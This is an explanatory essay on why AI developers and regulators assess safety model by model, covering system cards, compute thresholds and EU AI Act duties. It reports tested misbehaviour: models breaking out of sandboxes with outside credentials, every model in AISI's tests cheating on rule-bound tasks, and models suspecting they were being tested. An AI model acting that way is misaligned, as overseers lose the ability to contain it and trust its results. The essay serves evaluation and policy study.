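# Why AI developers assess safety one model at a time: organizational, legal and commercial reasons

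## What it means to assess one model at a time

Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, assess the safety of each model separately. Before releasing a new model, a company tests it for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, decides whether to release it and with which safeguards, and publishes a report on the results. Most laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, also treat models individually. They place duties on the developer of a particular model, often because its training took more than a set amount of computation.

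Most published safety assessments concern a single model, or a few models that a company launches together. The unit of assessment could instead be the product in which a model runs, a training run, a company, or a group of AI agents that interact. For example, METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, assessed a company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

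### Models, systems and agents

A model is a trained set of numerical parameters, called weights, that turns inputs into outputs. People usually use a model as part of an AI system, which also includes the software, tools, instructions and safeguards around it. A scaffold is the part of that software that gives the model tools, memory or other models to work with. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools and with little supervision of each step.

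*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Big Sleep, in which Google DeepMind connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. The paper describes it as the first agent of its type to discover a zero-day, a software flaw not yet known to the software's maker. The model's weights alone could not have opened the code or run the debugger.

Safeguards divide in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, published in November 2025 for a coding agent, separates model-level measures from product-level ones. At the model level, OpenAI trained the model to resist harmful tasks and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads). At the product level, it ran the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and let users restrict network access. Someone who obtained only the weights would get the safety training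 but not the sandbox.

A release decision is a developer's decision to make a model available to outside users. Internal deployment is the developer's use of a model inside the company. It often starts before release and can involve models that the company never sells.

### How one assessment runs

In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is more than 300 pages long and shows the usual parts of an assessment.

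Testers first need to decide which version of a model to test. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, and Anthropic took most of its results from the final ones. It used an earlier "helpful-only" version for much of its testing on biological and chemical weapons. This version lacked the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic used it so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Anthropic did not compare this version directly with the final model, but it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

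Capability tests measure what a model can do for someone who wants its help. Anthropic set two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons. The strongest piece of evidence on the higher threshold came from a harmless exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against an imagined crop disease. Three of the biologists had specialist knowledge of plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed every team with one. The teams took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The sample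 was small, and no team worked without the model to test that estimate. Anthropic concluded that the model should count as past the lower threshold but had not crossed the higher one, though it called the second judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

Behaviour tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Anthropic ran automated audits, reviewed records of pilot use and measured activity inside the model. It found that Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of a later version in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials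 or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Safeguard tests assess the whole system more than the model's weights. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and stop the main model from answering some of them. Anthropic reported at launch that outside participants in a bug bounty had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method for bypassing the safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during brief testing.

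At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decides how the new model affects the company's existing risk assessment. Each developer sets out its own version of this procedure in its safety framework, which is its published policy on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5 itself, but it also used outside testers' results in its risk findings and its launch decision.

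The published system card is the last part of the assessment. Anthropic pairs its cards with a Risk Report that covers all of its models, and uses each card to explain how one new model changes the overall risk, so each card depends on a judgment about all the models. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, approves of reporting changes this way but fears that it encourages a company to repeat old arguments after they have stopped being credible, because each new model weakens them only a little.

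Model cards are older than these tests. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, stating its intended uses and how well it performed for different groups of people. A typical machine-learning model then did one job, and one of the paper's worked examples was a model that detects smiles in photographs. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it still published one document for the new model, but called it a system card and put much more into it. The card covered outside experts' attempts to get help from GPT-4 with weapons and cyberattacks, the model's training, and OpenAI's usage policies and monitoring for abuse.

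### Where one model ends and another begins

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and went on sale at the same price. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that passed requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. It offered Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. It also planned to give selected biologists access with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones left in place. One card covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic chose which of them to examine for each test.

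Some results for Mythos 5 carried over to Fable 5. Anthropic expected the two to be about equally well behaved because they share an underlying model. The cybersecurity results did not carry over. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because Fable 5's classifiers caught the requests and Opus 4.8 answered them instead.

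Wider release also changed the risk, without any change to the weights. Because Fable 5 would be generally available, Anthropic had to consider whether it might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments. Neither danger had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with restricted access. Anthropic revised the card two days after the launch because it had changed how Fable 5 handled requests about building frontier AI models.

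Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again describes the two as configurations of one model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes their successors the same way. By then the general product used three sets of weights. Help Net Security reported that Opus 4.8 answered the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocked, and that Opus 5 answered the blocked biology requests.

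OpenAI had done the reverse in August 2025, when it sold several models under one name. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them during a conversation. Smaller versions of each took over when a user reached a usage limit, and software developers could also use an even smaller reasoning model. On its launch page, OpenAI called this combination both its "most useful model yet" and a "unified system".

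The GPT-5 system card uses six model labels, but one of them, gpt-5-thinking-pro, refers to the reasoning model running with more parallel computation when it answers. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests in that setting because it considered the results from the ordinary setting strong proxies. The card concentrates on the two main models and covers the others in an appendix. As a precaution, OpenAI rated one component of GPT-5, the reasoning model, "High" for biological and chemical capability. The router, which chooses the model that answers each question, kept learning from users' choices after launch, so the model that answered a given question could change.

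One system card can cover several models and still rate them differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity but rated only Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

Even when the name, the weights and the verdict match, the tests may cover something other than what customers get. METR examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 that, according to thezvi, was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports how that model behaved as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. Such tests can be good evidence about the weights, but the developer makes a further judgment in applying the results to the product.

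What counts as "one model" is therefore partly a convention. Shared weights are a good reason to group some results together, but they do not determine how many names a company sells the model under, how many model cards it writes or which safeguards count as part of what is being tested.

### Four explanations

There are four main explanations for why developers and lawmakers still focus on one model at a time, and they can all be partly true. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what each would lead us to expect when circumstances change.

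According to the risk explanation, developers assess the model because training creates the danger. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "model-level governance" for measures based on a model's capabilities. They say this approach assumes that those capabilities depend mainly on the computation and data used in training. They argue that a growing share of progress comes from "non-model gains": more computation at the time of use, better scaffolds, or access to restricted assets such as classified data. They want wider forms of governance to complement model-level work, which they expect to stay important. If developers choose what to assess according to risk, then as non-model gains grow they would begin to rate particular combinations of model and scaffold, and would retest an old model when a new scaffold made it much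 more capable.

The accountability explanation is that the model is a convenient place to assign responsibility. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and a co-author that is mainly about deliberate misuse, argues that people keep treating safety as a property of models because "it would be convenient for everyone if it were true". A company could then establish that its model was safe enough to release, and would be liable only if that guarantee failed. The essay gives no evidence of how any company or legislature chose its unit of assessment. Still, one sentence in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 serves a legal purpose by naming Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of the company's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area. If the unit of assessment follows accountability, it should change when the law makes a different party responsible, such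 as a firm that builds agents on another company's model, even if the danger stays the same.

The control explanation is based on how much power a developer has over each model. A developer can retrain its own model, remove the safety training for a test, or refuse to release the model. It has much less power over a rival's model, although it may well have access to one. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with other developers' models and ran some of those tests itself, but it could not have delayed a competitor's launch over a bad score. If the control explanation is right, a company should test its own agents together, but not with a rival's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on unintended communication between agents, part of which concerns messages from external agents. That is compatible with the explanation, since a developer can choose which messages to show its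 own model. It would count against the explanation if competitors regularly tested their agents together before either company released them.

Finally, a launch gives staff a deadline and the company a reason to publish. If this is why developers assess one model at a time, assessments should cluster around launches and be thin for updates and internal use. The record on updates is mixed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) covers the GPT-5.2 models and describes their safety measures as largely the same as before. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, has its own sections on jailbreaks, mental health and deception. The GPT-6 Astra card has at most a page on internal use, compared with almost thirty on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. A short published section is weak evidence of thin testing, because a company may do a good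 deal of testing that it does not publish.

The four explanations mostly predict the same thing at the launch of a new frontier model, when the weights are new, the legal duties apply, the developer can still hold the model back, and customers are waiting. They make different predictions about a model that a company uses but does not sell. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models from METR's study, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, but it suggests heavy reliance on a model that no customer could buy. If risk determines the unit of assessment, a model like that should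 get a full assessment by the time staff come to depend on it, but if launches determine it, the full assessment will wait until the company has something to sell.

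## The case that the danger is formed in training

Two papers from 2023 argued that the risk lies in the model itself, rather than in the products built on it or the people who use them, which would explain why developers assess models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing general-purpose models for the ability and the tendency to do harm on a very large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used similar reasoning to call for government rules on developing and releasing the most capable models.

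Many AI rules and proposals of the time classified AI by where people used it and set stricter duties for settings such as law enforcement. Shevlane and colleagues objected that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could pose a risk even in a setting that looked harmless. A general-purpose model used in a homework helper may contain as much information about toxins as the same model used in a laboratory.

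Employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write both papers, and one Anthropic employee helped write the first. People inside these companies therefore had a risk-based reason for testing models early. This does not show that the companies acted on that reason, and Anderljung and colleagues note that authorship does not imply an employer's endorsement.

### From one training run to many products

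The argument starts from how a model gets its abilities. Developers train it on a huge body of text and other data rather than programming its skills one by one. Training usually starts with predicting the next word or part of a word, and the model picks up skills that nobody specifically aimed for. According to Anderljung and colleagues, a model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have improved quite suddenly. They acknowledge that researchers dispute how real these jumps are. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that a developer cannot tell from its training plans which dangerous skills the finished model will have.

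Training also shapes what a model tends to do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests in which the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. All five cheated without being prompted to, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4). AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour. Five models from two companies are too few to separate the effect of training from that of ability with much confidence. But AISI set the tasks and rules, so the setting does not easily explain the differences between models.

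The high cost of training is a reason to intervene at the developer, and would be one even if much of the danger arose later. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, while using a finished model was vastly cheaper. Far more people can therefore afford to misuse a dangerous model than to make one. Rules on training have to reach only a small number of companies, but rules on use have to reach everyone, including criminals who will ignore them. Anderljung and colleagues list the high cost of training as an assumption that might fail. If millions of people could train such models, they say, it might make more sense to regulate use and build defences.

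After training, the developer copies the same weights into many products, along with any flaws in them. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe what safety engineers call "common mode" failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. Products that run on one model also have a shared component, the weights that produce their behaviour. Goemans and colleagues similarly warn of a "monoculture" in which one or a few models become dominant and a subtle flaw or harmful tendency in them could turn up everywhere.

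The firms that build those products would struggle to find such a flaw. Most of them reach the model through an API, which lets their software send it requests and receive answers. Shevlane and colleagues argue that nothing can replace the developer's own testing, because its researchers know how they designed the model and have deeper access to it than an API gives. Asking the model is also unreliable. In AISI's cheating tests, The Decoder reports, the models described their own behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

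Users sometimes find problems that developers missed. Anderljung and colleagues give examples, including a nonsense word that made GPT-3 malfunction, which a user discovered years after OpenAI first deployed the model. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. However, users mostly lack a way to repair the weights. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, but Anderljung and colleagues list fine-tuning among the ways a model can gain unexpected abilities after release.

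Developers also lose the ability to fix a model if its weights leak. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards, but it cannot recall copies on other people's machines. Thieves could also take the weights before release, which is one reason Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments might need to license development as well as deployment.

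Models with public weights now follow the leading models quite closely. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI found GLM-5.2, a public-weight model released in June 2026, matched the February 2026 model Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of 70 short cybersecurity tasks. In AISI's 2025 tests, such models had lagged by six to ten months. AISI cautions that the result cannot be used to predict whether public-weight models will also match the larger jumps that followed Opus 4.6. The narrower gap makes it more urgent to test a model before its weights become public. It also limits what a developer gains by withholding its own model after a bad result, since another organisation may soon publish one about as capable.

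Together, these steps support testing the weights once, before copies spread. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra follows this pattern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates the model itself "Critical" for cybersecurity and says it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". When OpenAI later built a line of always-on agents called dots on the same model, it covered them in an appendix to Astra's existing card and described them as based on existing model and agent capabilities (OpenAI, 2026).

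A tester cannot try out every product that someone might build with a model. Shevlane and colleagues therefore treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Because this rule assumes the worst about the user and the setting, a developer can judge the model before knowing who the customers will be.

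The rule works best for deliberate misuse of a general skill. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the danger is much the same whether the novice reaches it through a tutoring service or a coding tool, as long as the product passes the question on to the model. The rule works much less well for accidental harm. A small error about doses could endanger a patient if the model controls a syringe pump but would only be a nuisance in a quiz, and a tester who has only the model cannot know which use to prepare for.

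### Changing the model and nothing else

Recent papers more often qualify this argument than defend it outright. Goemans and colleagues raise their strongest version of it as an objection to their own position. According to this objection, scaffolds and extra computation can make a model more capable, but the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so the model would remain "the key leverage point". They reply that better scaffolds allow more people to reach dangerous results, even if the most dangerous results still require a frontier model.

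Testing can partly settle whether the model has that much influence. A tester can keep the task, tools and budget the same, change the model, and see how much the result changes.

AISI has done this with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model's goal is to extract sensitive data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original set-up, in which the model worked through a standard agent scaffold with common security tools. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes.

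AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the results from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts. Both had the same target and token limit, and according to the published design, the main difference between the runs was the model.

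The network was an easy target. The model started with access to it, there were no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model could do the same against well-defended ones. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% (95% confidence interval). The rise in the average number of steps is better evidence of a difference between the two models than the three completions are. Both models' results also depended on the token limit, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

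A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview. The snapshot finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, a rise that could easily be luck. However, it also finished a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, including the earlier snapshot. AISI concluded that large jumps "do not always require new model releases". This fits the claim that danger forms in training fairly well, because the weights changed while the name stayed the same. It is awkward for a company that ties its main assessment to a new name. In the same round of tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so the ability was not limited to one developer's methods.

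By December 2026 AISI had built a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

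The newer Astra model was also much cheaper to run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A table of successes and failures would show the two models as equal, even though an attacker could afford more than twice as many attempts with the newer one.

Help Net Security lists AISI's reservations about the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A mistake in setting up the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The simulated company was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any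 well-secured organisation. But The Jakarta Post quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models' novel behaviour led it to believe they can probably do more than it has reported. According to Help Net Security, AISI also thought that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

Astra also outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a different set of tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), while Sol solved 34 (15%). That gain is large but less dramatic than the one on Zero Energy, where the success rate rose from zero to 100%. Zero Energy is a single long task, so a moderate improvement in ability can be enough to move a model from never finishing it to finishing it every time.

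These comparisons are a good reason to test each new model and each substantial retraining of an old one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy were a poor guide to how its successors would behave. But the comparisons do not show that the model matters more than everything else, because the testers deliberately kept everything else the same. To compare the effect of a new model with that of a new scaffold, someone would have to vary both.

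### From testing every model to testing only models

Someone could accept every step so far and still think that developers should also assess products, companies or groups of agents. The conclusion that testing models is enough requires two more premises. The first is that the tests find the worst a model can do, so that no tool, scaffold, setting or combination of models added later will make it much more dangerous than the testers found. The second is that any harm that doesn't come from a particular model's abilities or tendencies is either small or someone else's job to prevent.

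Ordinary safety engineering gives reason to doubt this. McDermid and colleagues discuss a standard for road vehicles that lets engineers analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. They have found this difficult because engineers must consider every way someone might use the part. One electric motor they advised on could drive a single wheel or a whole rear axle, and analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual car. They make the same point about a humanoid robot, which needs to be gentle with frail people in a care home but in a factory mainly needs a dependable off switch for maintenance staff.

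A defender of upstream testing can reply that frontier tests look only for a few abilities that would be dangerous almost anywhere, and that testers can get close to the worst case by removing the model's refusals and giving it good tools. For some kinds of misuse, the further premise may then be roughly true on the day of the test, but it becomes less reliable as time passes and other models appear. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes the organisation's own cybersecurity tests, in which one AI model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made. Separate tests of the two models, each starting from an untouched system, would have missed this.

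The 2023 papers do not assert the further premise, and in places they deny it. Shevlane and colleagues call model evaluation "necessary but not sufficient". The first limitation they list is that risk depends on how an AI system interacts with a complex world, and one of their examples is a model that uses as tools other models released after it was tested. They exclude from their scope harm that depends heavily on wider social and economic forces, and harm from models that do important tasks badly. They also want developers to test each model with and without the tools, filters and other models that will be used alongside it.

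Anderljung and colleagues also write that "risk is often contextual" and that understanding a model's capabilities is not enough without following how those capabilities interact with institutions and incentives. They suggest repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment on released models, for example every three months, to account for new ways of improving them, and they describe regulation of frontier models as one part of a broader set of policies. Goemans and colleagues, writing three years later, want model-level governance "complemented rather than replaced". The essay *AI safety is not a model property*, which rejects the idea that a company can certify a model as safe in itself, therefore contradicts the further premise much more directly than it contradicts the reasons for testing models.

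If the danger forms during training, launch is a late time to look for it. Shevlane and colleagues recommend studying smaller models before a large training run, then testing at regular intervals during the run, with the option of pausing it. They say that even internal deployment of a highly capable model, notably as a coding assistant for the company's own AI researchers, could require an assessment beforehand. They also advise developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors that a particular model will be released by a particular date, so that they can still switch to a smaller or safer version if the results are bad.

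## Why statutes and compute thresholds attach duties to models

If a model can become dangerous during training, a law that depends on test results may apply too late. Lawmakers have mostly addressed this by setting compute thresholds. A developer has extra legal duties if a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds the threshold.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the EU had adopted its AI Act with a threshold ten times lower, 10^25. California later set its threshold at 10^26, and New York then did the same.

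### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lawmakers wanted to regulate the most capable models without burdening everyone who trains a model. They could not use capability as the trigger, because nobody can test a model before it exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) explains why training compute is a workable substitute.

More compute generally produces a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a good deal in capability. EU lawmakers acknowledged this in *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, which describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

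Compute is also easier to measure than other things that make a model capable, such as good data or a clever training method. It is a count of operations, which Pistillo and colleagues compare to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed. The count does not depend on which chips or software the developer used, but the industry has no standard way of measuring and reporting it.

Developers know early how much compute a large training run will use, because they have to reserve the chips and budget for it in advance. The EU relies on this. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks after it becomes known that a model will meet the threshold, which can be before training has finished.

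A large training run is hard to hide because it usually needs specialised chips, often in someone else's data centre. Companies that rent out computing power already record chip-hours for billing, so a regulator could check the compute a developer reports against those records. A developer could stay under the threshold by training with less compute, but would usually get a weaker model. Most universities and small companies never come near the threshold because training at that scale costs too much.

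Of the reasons for using training compute as a measure, only its link with capability concerns danger. The others are about making a law easy to apply, and they favour the model over other possible units. A training run's compute total is fixed once training ends. A product has no fixed total because a company can change the model inside it from one month to the next, and a group of agents may not have a fixed membership. A legislature that measures training compute is therefore largely committed to regulating by model.

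### Estimating training compute

For the kind of language model that developers now build, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

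Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute, one from the model's architecture and one from the hardware. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example of each. "Model A" has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The Commission puts its compute at 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which matches the formula. "Model H" has only 1 billion parameters but trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, and the Commission puts its compute at 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That figure is consistent with the chips running at about half their top speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second. Model H used almost nine times as much compute as the larger Model A, so a law based on model size alone would have ranked them in the wrong order.

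Now take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the figures that Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than half of California's. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

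A model with 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens comes out far lower:

6 × (2 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^24

This is about an eighth of the EU's threshold but above 10^23, the figure that helps to identify whether a model is general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer of the smaller model would normally have the EU's basic duties, such as documenting how the model works, but the law would not presume that the model poses a systemic risk.

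Suppose the developer then runs a hundred copies of this smaller model as agents that divide up a task. The total remains 1.2 × 10^24, because copying weights involves no training. The agents use about two operations per parameter for each token they process, so together they would match the computation of the entire training run after about 30 trillion tokens. This computation doesn't count towards the threshold unless the developer uses the agents' output to train a model. Recital 111 includes the computation spent on generating synthetic training data.

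A developer could also build several models below a threshold and combine their outputs, a concern that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Training nine separate models of this smaller size would take 1.08 × 10^25 operations in total, just over the EU's threshold, although each model would be far below it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act began as a product-safety law that sorted AI systems by use. ChatGPT appeared almost two years after the European Commission proposed the law (Carey 2025, *Regulating Uncertainty*), and a general-purpose model did not fit easily into categories based on use. The negotiators kept the categories for systems and added separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk.

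Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to things such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve.

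Under Article 51, a model can become subject to the stricter rules in two main ways. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, as shown by appropriate tests. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can argue that a model over this threshold does not belong in the category. The second is for the Commission to designate the model as having equivalent capabilities or impact, after considering matters such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, but the Commission can change it without a new law.

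Article 55 sets out what the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must then do. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy from a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

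The first duty covers only the model, but the second also covers what happens when people use it. The European Commission's *Recital 110* links systemic risk to a model's autonomy and access to tools, to "the effects of interaction and tool use", and to chain reactions that could affect an entire city. An assessment that ignored the products and agents built on a model would be hard to reconcile with this text.

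The definition in Article 3(65) nevertheless limits these wider duties. If a hundred agents running a modest model caused serious harm together, the harm would come from their number and interaction, and it might not be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission might designate the model because of its impact, but it would first have to notice the problem, and the duties would still fall on the model's provider.

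The Act also covers some internal use. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal processes are exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company whose researchers use an unreleased model to build its successor might argue that this is research.

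### What the Code of Practice adds

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how to carry out an assessment, which Article 55 does not. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that follows neither the Code nor a European standard, once one exists, has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". The companies that sign it recognise that they should also consider the architecture of the surrounding system, the software the model may become part of, and the computing resources available when it runs. The system is therefore a factor in the model's risk, but the provider must judge whether the model itself is acceptable.

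Providers must always consider four risks, and look for others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk, including a model's tendency to collude with other AI models or systems, its tendency towards "mis-coordination or conflict" with them, and its interactions with them more generally. The drafters evidently knew that some dangers arise between models, but they classified collusion and conflict as "propensities" of a model, as if a tester could find them by examining one model closely. Training can make a model more or less willing to go along with another agent's plan, so testing one model can reveal part of the risk. But whether two models end up in conflict also depends on the other model, which may belong to a different company.

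The testing rules in Appendix 3 require the provider to match the model's expected use, for example by giving the model an equivalent scaffold and the same access to tools, but they do not explicitly require a test with several interacting agents. A provider that plans to sell a service in which many copies of a model work together therefore has good reason to test them together. If another company builds the service, the rule covers it only when the provider knows that similar models are used that way and cannot rule out the same use of its own model.

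The Code also requires a provider to assess a model fully before placing it on the market, and to run lighter tests at points the provider chooses in advance. The provider can define those points by the amount of training compute used so far, by stage of development, or by changes in the inference compute or tools available to the model. A new scaffold could therefore lead to a new test even if the weights stayed the same.

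Some provisions instead reduce repeated work on minor variants. A provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if it scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. One effect is that the provider need not bring in independent outside testers for the risk in question. This approach relies heavily on the provider's ability to foresee new kinds of harm, which is hardest when the harm comes from how others use or combine the models.

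### Carey's blind spot

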